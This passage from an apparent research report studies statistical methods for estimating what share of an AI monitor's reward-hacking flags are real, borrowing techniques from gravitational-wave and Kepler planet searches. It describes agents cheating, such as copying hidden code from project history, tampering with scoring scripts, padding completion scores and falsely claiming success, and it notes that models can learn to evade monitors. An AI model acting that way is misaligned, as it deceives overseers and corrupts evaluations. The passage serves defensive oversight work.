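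The bound is most useful when hacks are very rare. If the batch had 20 hacks instead of 200, Storey's estimate would average 20 but have a typical error of about 100, so it might come out at 120 or below zero. The lower bound would usually be zero or a handful, from which the developer could correctly conclude that the scores hardly distinguish this batch from an honest one.

Meinshausen and Rice show that every method shares this limitation. If the number of real cases is far below the square root of the number of tests, no method can recover the full number unless the individual signals are very strong. The square root is 100 for 10,000 rollouts. For 100 billion TAOS measurements, it is about 316,000, far more than the number of occultations anyone expected.

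The guarantee still requires independent tests and a correct null. Suppose a developer believes the monitor's false-positive rate is 3.5% when it is really 5%. A batch with no hacks would produce 500 flags, and the method would report at least 93 hacks with 95% confidence.

### Gravitational waves and shifted clocks

Gravitational-wave detectors record tiny changes in length as a wave from two merging black holes or neutron stars passes through the Earth. A case is a moment when the data resemble such a wave. Instrument glitches can look similar, and nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves to record its noise alone.

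Analysts therefore use time slides. A real wave reaches all detectors within a small fraction of a second. If analysts shift one detector's recording by much more than that and search again, real waves no longer line up, and any match between detectors is a coincidence of noise. They can repeat this with many different shifts, and *Methods for Identifying and Characterizing Gravitational-wave Transients* (2026) describes a search program that builds up about 1,000 years of null data this way. Time slides keep each detector's glitches exactly as they occurred, but they can't reproduce a disturbance that hits two detectors together.

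Each search program, or pipeline, then gives every candidate a probability of astrophysical origin:

p_astro(x) = R_astro f(x) ÷ (R_astro f(x) + R_noise b(x))

Here x is the candidate's score, f and b are the score distributions of real signals and noise, and R_astro and R_noise are their total rates. This is the two-groups model again, and p_astro is one minus the local false discovery rate. The main difference from Efron's approach is that astronomers estimate f by adding simulated waves to the data and recording their scores, rather than inferring it from the observed scores. They base the simulated waves on the mergers they have already found.

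Adding up each candidate's probability of being real gives the expected number of real signals in a list. The newest catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2026), lists 13 weak candidates that only the MBTA pipeline rated above 0.5. MBTA's probabilities for them range from 0.52 to 0.78 and add up to 8.5, so by its estimate four or five of the 13 are noise.

The other pipelines gave lower ratings, and such disagreement is common. The catalogue adds 161 candidates that at least one of four pipelines rated at 50% or more. All four agreed on only 53 of them, and 49 reached 50% in just one pipeline. One of the four searches only for black-hole pairs in data from the two LIGO detectors, so it could not have found every candidate. The pipelines nearly always agree on loud signals but can differ widely on weaker ones. For example, one pipeline rated a candidate from April 2024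 at 2% and another rated it at 98%. Only one detector was running at the time, so there was no second recording to shift, and each pipeline had to estimate the null another way.

These disagreements make the catalogue less pure than its highest scores suggest. The collaborations study in detail only the 104 candidates for which, by at least one pipeline's estimate, noise would produce an equally good match less than once a year. If the highest probability for each candidate were correct, fewer than two of the 104 would be noise, but the collaborations estimate that about 88% are real signals and about 13 are noise. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, and a developer who flags a rollout when any one of four monitors is confident would make the same mistake. Another 1,725 candidates fall below the 50% line, and the collaborations expect about 32 of them, or 2%,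 to be real.

The noise estimates have needed correcting. Real waves can leak into the noise sample and make noise look louder than it is, just as hacks can contaminate a reference set, so the GstLAL pipeline now leaves out ten seconds around each confirmed candidate. A normalisation error had also made its probabilities too low. Correcting it multiplied the odds by about 3.6, enough to raise a candidate from 50% to 78%. In another case, GstLAL first calculated that noise would imitate a certain signal less than once in 100,000 years. With more background data, the estimate became roughly once in 35 days, because the early noise sample had contained almost nothing near that candidate's score.

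Retracted and downgraded alerts provide one rough check on the false-alarm rates. The collaborations immediately alert other astronomers when the calculated false-alarm rate is below one per 30 days, which allows up to about ten false alerts over the 293-day run. They sent 114 alerts, retracted nine, and later downgraded about five others to probable noise. The total of about 14 is fairly close to the expected number, although a retraction reflects expert judgement rather than a known answer.

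### Planets in upside-down data

NASA's Kepler telescope looked for planets by recording the brightness of stars over several years. A planet that crosses in front of its star causes a small dip in brightness once per orbit. A case here is a repeating dip strong enough to pass the search threshold. A program called the Robovetter then accepts or rejects each case. The final catalogue contains 4,034 planet candidates.

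In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, Thompson and colleagues (2017) measured how many candidates were false alarms by running the search and the Robovetter on two altered versions of the real data. In the first, they turned the brightness curves upside down, so planets caused peaks, which the search ignores. In the second, they shuffled the order of the telescope's observing seasons, so a planet's dips no longer came at regular intervals. Anything the software accepted as a planet in these data was a false alarm.

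They needed both versions because each keeps a different kind of noise. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025) explains that inversion preserves oscillations from the camera's electronics, which look nearly the same upside down. Scrambling preserves the chance alignment of sudden drops in a pixel's sensitivity, which inversion would turn into harmless jumps. A few real objects also produced detections in the inverted data, such as a star whose companion briefly magnifies its light, and the team removed them from the null.

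The altered data show what fraction of false alarms the Robovetter rejects. Suppose it rejects 98% of them, and in some range of the real data it rejected 1,960 dips and accepted 80. There were then about 2,000 false alarms in that range, and about 40 got through, making up half of the 80 candidates. If the rejection rate were really 99%, only about 20 would have got through, and a quarter of the candidates would be false alarms. When false alarms greatly outnumber planets, a one-point error in the rejection rate changes the estimate a lot, just as a small error in a monitor's false-positive rate does.

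For orbits shorter than 100 days, Thompson and colleagues found that more than 98% of the candidates were not due to noise. For weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days around stars roughly like the Sun, only about 50% were not. These signals are harder to distinguish from noise because a planet with a long orbit produces few dips during the mission, and a small planet's dips are faint. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, Bryson and colleagues (2019) also noticed a possible small excess of candidates with periods close to that of the telescope's own orbit, about a year, which is where astronomers would look for another Earth.

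Bryson and colleagues then estimated how many planets with a size and orbital period within 20% of Earth's there are around stars similar to the Sun or somewhat cooler. They got about 0.034 per star without correcting for false alarms and 0.015 with the correction. The uncertainties are wide, but the correction more than halved the estimate of the quantity the mission was mainly meant to measure.

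The reliability figures have two weaknesses. The Kepler team also used the inverted and scrambled data to tune the Robovetter's thresholds, which could make it look better at rejecting false alarms than it is on new data. The altered data also don't measure how often real dips have a cause other than a planet, such as two stars that eclipse each other. *A Unified Treatment of Kepler Occurrence to Trace Planet Evolution I* (2023) treats these astrophysical false positives separately and multiplies the two reliabilities. A candidate with a 50% chance of not being noise and a 90% chance of not being a pair of stars has an overall reliability of 45%. Astrophysical false positives are like honest rollouts that do something odd but legitimate.

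### Breaking the signal in rollouts

Analysts apply time slides, inversion and scrambling to recorded data to destroy the signal while keeping most of the noise. The closest equivalent for rollouts needs two monitors. A developer could shuffle one monitor's scores among rollouts of the same task and count how often both monitors flag the same rollout by chance.

Suppose the running example has two such monitors, each with 503 flags, and their errors are independent. Both would flag 128 hacks and 12 honest rollouts. Shuffling predicts about 25 chance matches, so the developer would estimate that 82% of the 140 shared flags are real, but the true share is 91%. The estimate is too low because the shuffled scores still include the hacks, like real waves in a noise sample. Shared errors bias the estimate more. If the second monitor also flags a fifth of the honest rollouts that the first one flags,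 there are 69 false matches instead of 12. Shuffling still predicts 25, because it can't reproduce shared errors, just as a time slide can't reproduce noise that affects both detectors together. The developer would then estimate 87%, but the true share is 65%.

With one monitor, the developer has to remove the signal before generating the rollouts, by closing the loophole and running the same model on the same prompts again. This preserves the task difficulty, the model's habits and the monitor's biases, but loses any false flags that the loophole itself causes. Suppose 100 of the example's 343 false flags come from honest agents that opened the scoring script only to understand the task. With the script hidden, the new batch would produce about 248 flags. Subtracting these from the original 503 would put the share of real hacks among the original flags at 51%, when it is actually 32%.

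Removing a hint from the prompt, as in experiments with the TRACE monitor, has a similar flaw. A model that solves the problem honestly may still mention the hint, and that mention disappears along with the hint. Removing the hint can also add noise, because a model that used to copy the answer now has to attempt a problem it may be unable to solve, and a long, confused attempt may look suspicious. The developer could instead replay each rollout from just before the model used the hint. This would keep the earlier steps, but they would include any plan to cheat that the model had already written down, so some of the signal would survive.

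A star's brightness doesn't depend on what astronomers later do with the recording, but a model may behave differently once the loophole is gone. Kepler's use of two imperfect nulls suggests a partial remedy. Besides hiding the scoring script, the developer could run a batch where agents can read the script but not change it. Honest agents would still open it, so their false flags would remain. Some agents would also try to tamper with it and fail, and the developer would wrongly count their flags as false. If half of the 200 would-be hackers tried, and the monitor flagged 80 of them, this batch would produce about 427 flags and an estimated true share of 15%. That estimate is too low and the hidden script's estimate of 51% is too high, so the true share of 32% lies between them. The range is wide, but it requires no labels and no assumption about the shape of the null. This method still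 works only for loopholes the developer knows about.

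## What do real monitor scores look like, and has anyone tested the methods on them?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of these methods on AI monitors. Such a test would fit an empirical null or a local false discovery rate to a reward-hacking monitor's scores, then compare the estimated share of real hacks with the share according to labels. However, researchers have published enough about monitor scores to show which of the methods' assumptions are doubtful.

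The closest study, Perets and Mannor's *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), concerns a different kind of judge. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers from several models with those of a fixed baseline model, and looked for prompts, out of 805, on which the judge's preferences were more than random. They used the judge's preferences on six models' answers as evidence and the majority of its preferences on six other models' answers as the truth, so both came from the same judge. Their local fdr method selected about 168 prompts, 4% of them wrong by that standard, while the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a rough substitute for p-values selected 48. They assumed a theoretical null in which every possible number of wins is equally likely, so they did not test whether a null can be learned from scores.

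Other work uses parts of the approach. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) computes conformal p-values using prompts known not to cause hallucinations as the reference null. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) compares Storey's estimate of the null share with two alternatives for identifying which texts a model trained on. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates how common a class is from repeated judgments, without labels. In simulation, its method overestimated the share by 21 percentage points when the judge could barely tell the classes apart. DISCO, from Madras and colleagues, tests patterns of behaviour rather than flagged rollouts.

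### Judges that answer near 0 or near 100

The broadest set of judge scores comes from the RH-Detect benchmark. Quan and colleagues had six language models score 5,021 transcripts from six of its eleven datasets. The stronger judges scored most honest transcripts near 0 and most hacks near 100, always in whole numbers. Scores like these help a reviewer but are very hard to fit with a bell curve.

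Suppose in the running example 9,457 honest rollouts score between 0 and 10 and the other 343 score above 50. A normal curve fitted to the cluster near 0 might have a standard deviation of 3, which would put a threshold of 50 more than 15 standard deviations above its mean. The developer would expect no false flags and conclude that all 503 flags were real, when only 32% are. The honest rollouts that the judge misreads form a separate small cluster, and the developer can't estimate its size from the shape of the main one.

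Converting the scores to log-odds would spread out the crowded ends, but tied scores would stay tied, and 0 and 100 have no finite log-odds. It may be better to use the judge's internal probabilities instead of the number it writes. Quan and colleagues got a continuous score this way from a small model they trained as a detector, dividing the probability it gave to "YES" by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". However, training also made the model much more confident in some of its mistakes, and confident mistakes about honest rollouts would give the null a heavy upper tail.

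The weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, gave honest transcripts a broad range of scores, so its histogram may be easier to fit. But at a threshold of 50, it wrongly flagged 35.3% of honest transcripts, compared with 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

About 51% of the benchmark's transcripts are hacks, far more than most developers would expect in practice. Quan and colleagues' accuracy figures and false-positive rates imply the following shares of true hacks among flagged transcripts, both for the benchmark and for a batch with the running example's 2% hack rate.

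| Judge | False-positive rate | True share among flags, 51% hacks | True share among flags, 2% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 72% | 5% |

Honest transcripts are also a minority in the benchmark, so nobody could fit an empirical null to it as it stands.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested detection of a problem with a lower rate, agents that claim success when they have failed. A small text classifier that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false claims. Half its flags were wrong, which implies that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. The best language-model judge caught only 13% of the false claims when it flagged the same number of runs.

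### One null for many kinds of task

The four strongest judges that scored all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two with long transcripts of agents using tools, METR's MALT and TRACE (a dataset unrelated to the TRACE monitor). Most of the lost accuracy came from missed hacks, as the share of hacks caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points. Like any hacks that look ordinary, the missed hacks mainly make the estimated total number of hacks too low.

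Pooling short and long transcripts causes the same problem as pooling easy and hard tasks. If the false-positive rate in the running example were 1% on the short half of the rollouts and 6% on the long half, true hacks could make up 65% of the flags on short transcripts and 19% of those on long ones. Even a perfect pooled null would give 32% for both.

Separate nulls for different groups of transcripts would fix this, but it isn't clear how to group them. Quan and colleagues note that the tool-use datasets differ from the others in length, format, task type and labelling method all at once. GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate on tool use than on the rest, so a grouping that suits one judge may not suit another.

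Monitor scores for honest rollouts on a single task may not form one group either. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and can cheat to raise its completion score. He labelled each attempt by replaying it and checking whether the agent had used a known trick. A small judge flagged 20 of 35 honest failures and 4 of 9 honest successes. If honest failures do look more suspicious, the shape of the null distribution of scores depends on how often the agent fails. The evidence is weak, because the samples are small and a larger experiment, with 162 failures and 113 successes, found only a modest difference.

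The judge's prompt had a much larger effect. With different instructions, the same judge flagged none of the 35 honest failures, but it caught only 4 of 14 exploit attempts instead of 13. A developer who rewords the prompt therefore needs to estimate the null again.

Kezendirane also scripted an exploit that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent raises its completion percentage by adding irrelevant orders to its list and completing them. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, usually described this behavior correctly but flagged none of the first 5 episodes, which all scored 0.10 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of 25 later ones. No statistical method could recover these hacks from that judge's scores.

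### Continuous scores from probes and embeddings

Some monitors use a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers, and its continuous output suits these methods better than a whole-number score from 0 to 100. The probes below were trained using labelled examples or models deliberately trained to hack, so they aren't unsupervised. A developer who runs one on new, unlabelled rollouts still has to estimate how many flags are real.

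How a probe combines its evidence affects the shape of the null. One version of the monitor in *hacktrace* adds up the standardised outputs of 88 linear classifiers. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, but these classifiers all score the same response and are far from independent. Another version scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the eight highest scores. An average of the largest values usually has a longer upper tail than lower tail, even when the individual scores are normal. It also tends to be higher for longer responses, which have more tokens to choose from. A normal null would then predict too few false flags, especially on long responses.

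In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) averaged their probe's output over all tokens and several layers. They fine-tuned models on data containing between 0% and 100% reward-hacking examples, and the average score generally rose with that percentage. The rise could mean that more responses were hacks, or that every response had shifted slightly towards hacking. With an empirical null, a small shift in every response would become part of the baseline, and none of it would count as hacking.

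A third kind of score comes from an embedding, which represents each rollout as a point so that similar rollouts lie close together. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trained a small embedding model on Terminal-Wrench, a set of agent transcripts from tasks with known exploits, and then trained a linear classifier on the points. On tasks held out from training, the classifier caught 83% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. Without the agent's written reasoning in the transcripts, it caught only 9%.

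The training method probably splits the honest scores into several clusters, because it arranges the points by whether the agent hacked, whether it earned the reward, and whether its instructions told it to hack. Points from agents that solved the task honestly despite being told to hack should therefore lie closer to the hacks than points from honest agents that were never told to. A single bell curve fitted to the largest honest cluster could miss the honest cluster nearest the hacks.

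The usual measure of these monitors is AUC, the probability that a random hack scores higher than a random honest rollout. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so two monitors with the same AUC can have histograms with very different shapes. The *hacktrace* monitor's within-problem AUC of 0.997 is therefore almost no evidence of whether an empirical null would fit. Scores can also drift when developers use a monitor as a training signal, because models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports.

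In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probe thresholds set to allow a given false-alarm rate produce that rate on new cases. None of the four tests involved reward hacking, but a reference null has the same problem. In one test, agents read tool outputs containing malicious instructions, and Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt at a task set off the probe. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases must have differed from those used to set the threshold.

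If the false-positive rate in the running example rose by a similar factor, from 3.5% to 6.5%, a developer who still expected 343 false flags would estimate that 57% of flagged rollouts were true hacks, when the actual share was 20%.

Gao also shows that a probe with a high AUC can miss every unsafe case at a low false-alarm rate. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt when Gao set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. To be 95% confident of staying within that rate, a developer needs at least 59 independent safe cases. One test had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent cases, and they make a false alarm on that task more likely. If each safe task had ten attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe tasks would have at least one.

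### Comparing groups of agents with Hodoscope

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, avoids the null by comparing groups of agents. It breaks each rollout into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite". The tool places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map, then calculates

difference at a point = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

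A reviewer looks first at the places where one group is unusually dense. On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a repository, one such place was full of commands that read the project's history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in that history, and agents were copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell, with MiniMax-M2.5 dropping from 50.0% to 18.8%.

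Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before finding the first confirmed problem. On three benchmarks, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would read an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order, which is 6 to 23 times fewer.

These figures measure how quickly a reviewer finds one example, not how many of the highlighted actions are misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, "not as a statistical test", and deliberately report no precision for the tool. A difference may only reflect one group's preference for another way of debugging. If every group uses the same exploit equally often, the difference largely disappears.

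A developer could get closer to an estimate by dividing the densities instead of subtracting them. If the comparison group were honest and otherwise behaved like the target group, its density divided by the target's would give a slightly cautious estimate of the local fdr for each action. The comparison group would then be a reference null, so it could be contaminated or its scores could be shifted. The developer would still have to turn results for actions into results for whole rollouts.

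It may be possible to check an estimate without reading transcripts by comparing it with the drop in successes after a loophole is closed. When the Commit0 repair closed its loophole, MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than 60% of its successes. A monitor-based estimate that hacks made up 10% of that model's successes would clearly have been wrong.

### The missing experiment

A proper test needs labels more reliable than the estimates it checks. In METR's MALT dataset, people reviewed 2,690 runs, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed concerning behaviour. Only 103 of the runs show a model bypassing a task's constraints without being told to misbehave. METR warns that the frequencies in the dataset don't show how common such behaviour is.

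The other 8,229 runs would make a larger honest group, but METR expects a label error of 6%, which is too high for testing estimates at a hack rate of 2%.

The *hacktrace* data would work better. Its test set has 40,552 coding attempts on 315 problems, including 7,944 labelled as shortcuts. A language model supplied most of the labels, and a human audit of 305 attempts, assisted by another model, confirmed 97% of their labels. All the attempts come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so the results might not apply to stronger agents. Labelling errors would also matter in batches with few hacks. If 1% of the attempts labelled honest were really shortcuts, a batch of 10,000 with 50 known hacks would contain about 100 unknown ones. The researcher should therefore have people recheck the high-scoring attempts labelled honest.

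The experiment could run as follows:

1. Score every attempt with a monitor that did not train on these problems, and hide the labels from whoever fits the nulls.
2. Build batches of 10,000 in which hacks make up 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%, plus one batch with no hacks.
3. Fix the threshold, the conversion of the scores and the fitting interval without using the labels.
4. Fit each null, including central matching, truncated maximum likelihood, the Fourier method, the mirror image of the low scores, and a reference null from honest attempts at other problems.
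5. Compare each estimated share of real hacks among the flags with the actual share.
6. Repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times, resampling problems together with all their attempts, and check how often the 95% intervals contain the actual share.

The researcher should run it once with the hacks spread over many problems and once with them concentrated in a few. A second round should use a judge that returns whole numbers, and a third should use long tool-use transcripts. CheatBench is one of the RH-Detect datasets that Quan and colleagues did not score. It has 4,431 usable transcripts from agents that nobody told to cheat, and 19% of the transcripts are labelled as cheating.

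The table shows what central matching would give if the scores followed the running example's two bell curves exactly, with no random noise.

| Hack rate | Flags | Actual true share | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 388 | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 503 | 32% | 31% |
| 10% | 1,115 | 72% | 69% |
| 40% | 3,410 | 94% | 89% |

The method therefore works at all four rates under ideal conditions. If much larger errors persisted over many real batches, they would come from the shape of the scores or the way they cluster.

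A reasonable standard for success would be a typical error of at most ten percentage points at hack rates of 2% and 10%. In the running example, a person who labelled 20 randomly chosen flags would get about the same accuracy in 3 to 13 hours, so a less accurate estimate would save little work. The 95% intervals should contain the actual share in at least 90% of batches. For the batch with no hacks, the estimate should usually stay below 10%. A method should meet these standards with at least two monitors and on two benchmarks, using the same settings throughout.

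If the reference null succeeded where the fitted nulls failed, the central scores probably don't predict the tail, and developers should focus on collecting honest rollouts. If the reference null failed too, honest scores probably vary too much from problem to problem for one null to cover them.

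## How do other methods compare, with no labels or with a few?

A developer with 503 flagged rollouts can have people label some of them instead of waiting for that experiment. A fitted null is only worth using if it gives a better estimate than labeling would with the same effort.

### Labelling a random sample of flags

The simplest method is to draw 100 of the 503 flags at random, have people read them, and report the share they confirm. In the running example they would confirm about 32. The usual 95% interval is that share plus or minus

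1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of labels)

which is about 9 points, or 8 after allowing for the fact that the sample is a fifth of all the flags. The reading takes 17 to 67 hours.

A random sample of about 100 labels has a typical error of about four points. A null fitted to 10,000 independent rollouts has the same typical error if the honest scores follow a bell curve, so at best it replaces about 100 labels. But the fitted null can be off by 40 points or more, and unlike the random sample, it relies on an assumption about the shape of the scores.

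If the developer draws each flag separately, the interval is right for this batch even if the flags are clustered by prompt. It becomes too narrow if reviewers save time by reading several flags from one prompt. With five flags from each of 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between labels on the same prompt, the design effect is 3 and the interval widens to 16 points either way. The interval is also too narrow for new prompts, because hacks are concentrated in a few prompts and even labelling all 503 flags would not remove the uncertainty this causes.

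Ignoring clusters can make equally good agents appear to differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports a simulation in which eight equally good agents attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when each repository was treated as a unit.

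Reviewer error biases the estimate, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce that bias. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real hacks and wrongly confirm 10% of false flags. They would confirm about 35% of the flags instead of 32%. The difference is small because hacks and honest rollouts are both common among flags, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the same reviewers read random rollouts, they would report a hack rate of almost 12% instead of 2%. Reviewers may also do worse on technical material. Annotators for *PreAct-Bench* had an agreement coefficient of 0.54 on academic scenarios but only 0.36 on cybersecurity, although the researchers required a background in the field and discarded the weakest annotators.

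### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

A developer who already knows the monitor's error rates doesn't need to read any flags. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests:

hack rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The calculation that earlier turned 503 flags into 200 hacks gives the hack rate. Multiplying that rate by the sensitivity, or catch rate, and dividing by the flag rate gives the share of flags that are true hacks.

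Suppose the flag rate is 5% and the sensitivity is 80%. If the false-positive rate is 3.5%, the hack rate is 2.0% and about 31% of flags are true hacks. If the false-positive rate is 4.5% instead, the hack rate is 0.7% and about 11% of flags are true hacks. As before, the share of flags that are true hacks hardly depends on the sensitivity.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a related estimator. For small errors, a mistake in the assumed false-positive rate does N times as much harm as an equal mistake in sensitivity, where N is the number of ordinary cases per failure. In the running example, N is 49.

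Pinterest has this problem when it estimates what fraction of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 70% of the flag rate. False positives push the figure up, so the Pinterest team treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts have checked the items behind it.

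The correction also requires error rates that fit the current batch. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's J (its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate) on biology questions was 0.18 for answers from one model and 0.53 for answers from another. In a simulated comparison of two models, using one model's error rates to correct both could be worse than no correction. A developer takes the same risk by correcting the current batch with a monitor's error rates from last month's checkpoint.

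Long transcripts are likely to cause trouble. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges of web agents, whose sensitivity fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories to 0.18–0.48 on the longest. Estimating separate error rates for each kind of trajectory takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated trajectories into 48 kinds, 600 labels gave adequate coverage for only 21% of the target agent's trajectories, and the corrected success rate was off by 0.19 on average. Labelling a random 12% of the target agent's own episodes cut that error to about 0.02.

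### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the monitor's verdict on every case, then uses a random labelled sample to measure how far those verdicts are off:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled cases

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the second term keeps the interval valid even if the predictions are poor, provided the predictions were made without using the labels. If the labels were used, the prediction errors look too small and the interval is too narrow.

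A valid method can still give an imprecise estimate. Suppose the developer labels 100 random rollouts from the whole batch to estimate the hack rate, and uses the monitor's flags as yes-or-no predictions. The labels alone give roughly 2%, plus or minus 2.7 points. Plain PPI widens the margin to 3.8 points, because the monitor's 383 mistakes outnumber the 200 hacks. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen to reduce the variance, about 0.31 here, which brings the margin down to 2.4 points, still larger than the hack rate. When hacks are this rare, it is better to label flagged rollouts.

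*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the main estimators on simulated batches of 2,000 cases. The share of positive cases ranged from 10% to 90%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) from 0.6 to 0.8, and the number of labels from about 20 to 200. PPI++ and an estimator based on efficient influence functions, which are equivalent in large samples, gave the narrowest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. Maximum likelihood, which fits the positive share and both error rates together, gave intervals nearly as narrow. With the weakest judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

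The methods ranked in the same order on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With a tenth of the votes as labels, 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide for the best three methods, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. None of these tests covers a 2% hack rate, but a true share of 32% among flags is well within the simulated range.

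Shen and colleagues did slightly better than PPI++ by keeping the judge's error rates within a plausible range, calculated from the labels. Their method adds a little bias but reduces random error, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. Fitting it separately at different levels of judge confidence increased that reduction to about 30%, mostly when there were few labels.

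All such methods lose accuracy because they have to estimate the judge's error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's failure rate was below a limit, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. Every practical method detected safe models less often than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

### Inferring errors from agreement among monitors

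Latent-class models need no labels. They treat whether each rollout is a hack as an unobserved variable, and fit the hack rate and error rates that best explain how often several monitors agree. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that once you know whether a rollout is a hack, one monitor's verdict doesn't help you predict another's.

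Two monitors aren't enough. Their verdicts supply three independent numbers (how often both flag a rollout, only the first does, or only the second does), but there are five unknowns, the hack rate and two error rates for each monitor. With three monitors there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues show how to solve for the hack rate θ. Count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, and let c12, c13 and c23 be the covariances between the monitors' verdicts. Let T be the average product of all three monitors' deviations from their own flag rates. Then

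T² ÷ (c12 × c13 × c23) = (1 − 2θ)² ÷ (θ(1 − θ))

The error rates cancel out. For three monitors like the one in the running example, the left side is about 47, which gives a hack rate of 2%.

The Hui–Walter method, which epidemiologists use for medical tests, needs only two monitors if there are two groups with different hack rates. This gives six independent observed frequencies and six unknowns, as long as each monitor's error rates are the same in both groups. One group could be rollouts where the scoring code is visible, and the other rollouts where it is hidden. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers and suggests splitting the data statistically when no natural groups exist.

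When monitors share mistakes, these models give wrong estimates but still fit the data. Suppose 200 of the 9,800 honest rollouts resemble hacks, and each monitor independently flags 80% of them, just as it does with real hacks. Each monitor also raises 183 other false flags, independently of the other monitors. Every monitor still has 503 flags, of which 160 are real. But the pattern of agreement is exactly what 400 hacks would produce, so the model estimates that 64% of each monitor's flags are real, rather than the true 32%. If all three monitors instead miss the same 40 hacks and catch the other 160, the model estimates that there are only 160 hacks and that each monitor catches all of them, although its estimate of the share of real flags stays close to 32%.

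AI judges share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the design-effect formula. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Accuracy-weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Asking one model several times doesn't solve the problem either, because *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found strong correlation between repeated answers for every model and prompt it examined.

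*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if errors can be correlated in any way, agreement alone is consistent with any hack rate from 0 to 100%. Assuming that hacks attract at least as many flags as honest rollouts doesn't narrow that range, but a limit on an error rate does. For example, the upper bound from 10,000 reference rollouts was used earlier to show that at least 19% of flags were real.

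A small audit is also safer than a panel of monitors. When Ameur and colleagues increased the correlation between three simulated judges, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from under 1 percentage point to 3.4. Labelling a random 10% of cases kept the average error below 1 point throughout.

### Using the scores to choose which flags to read

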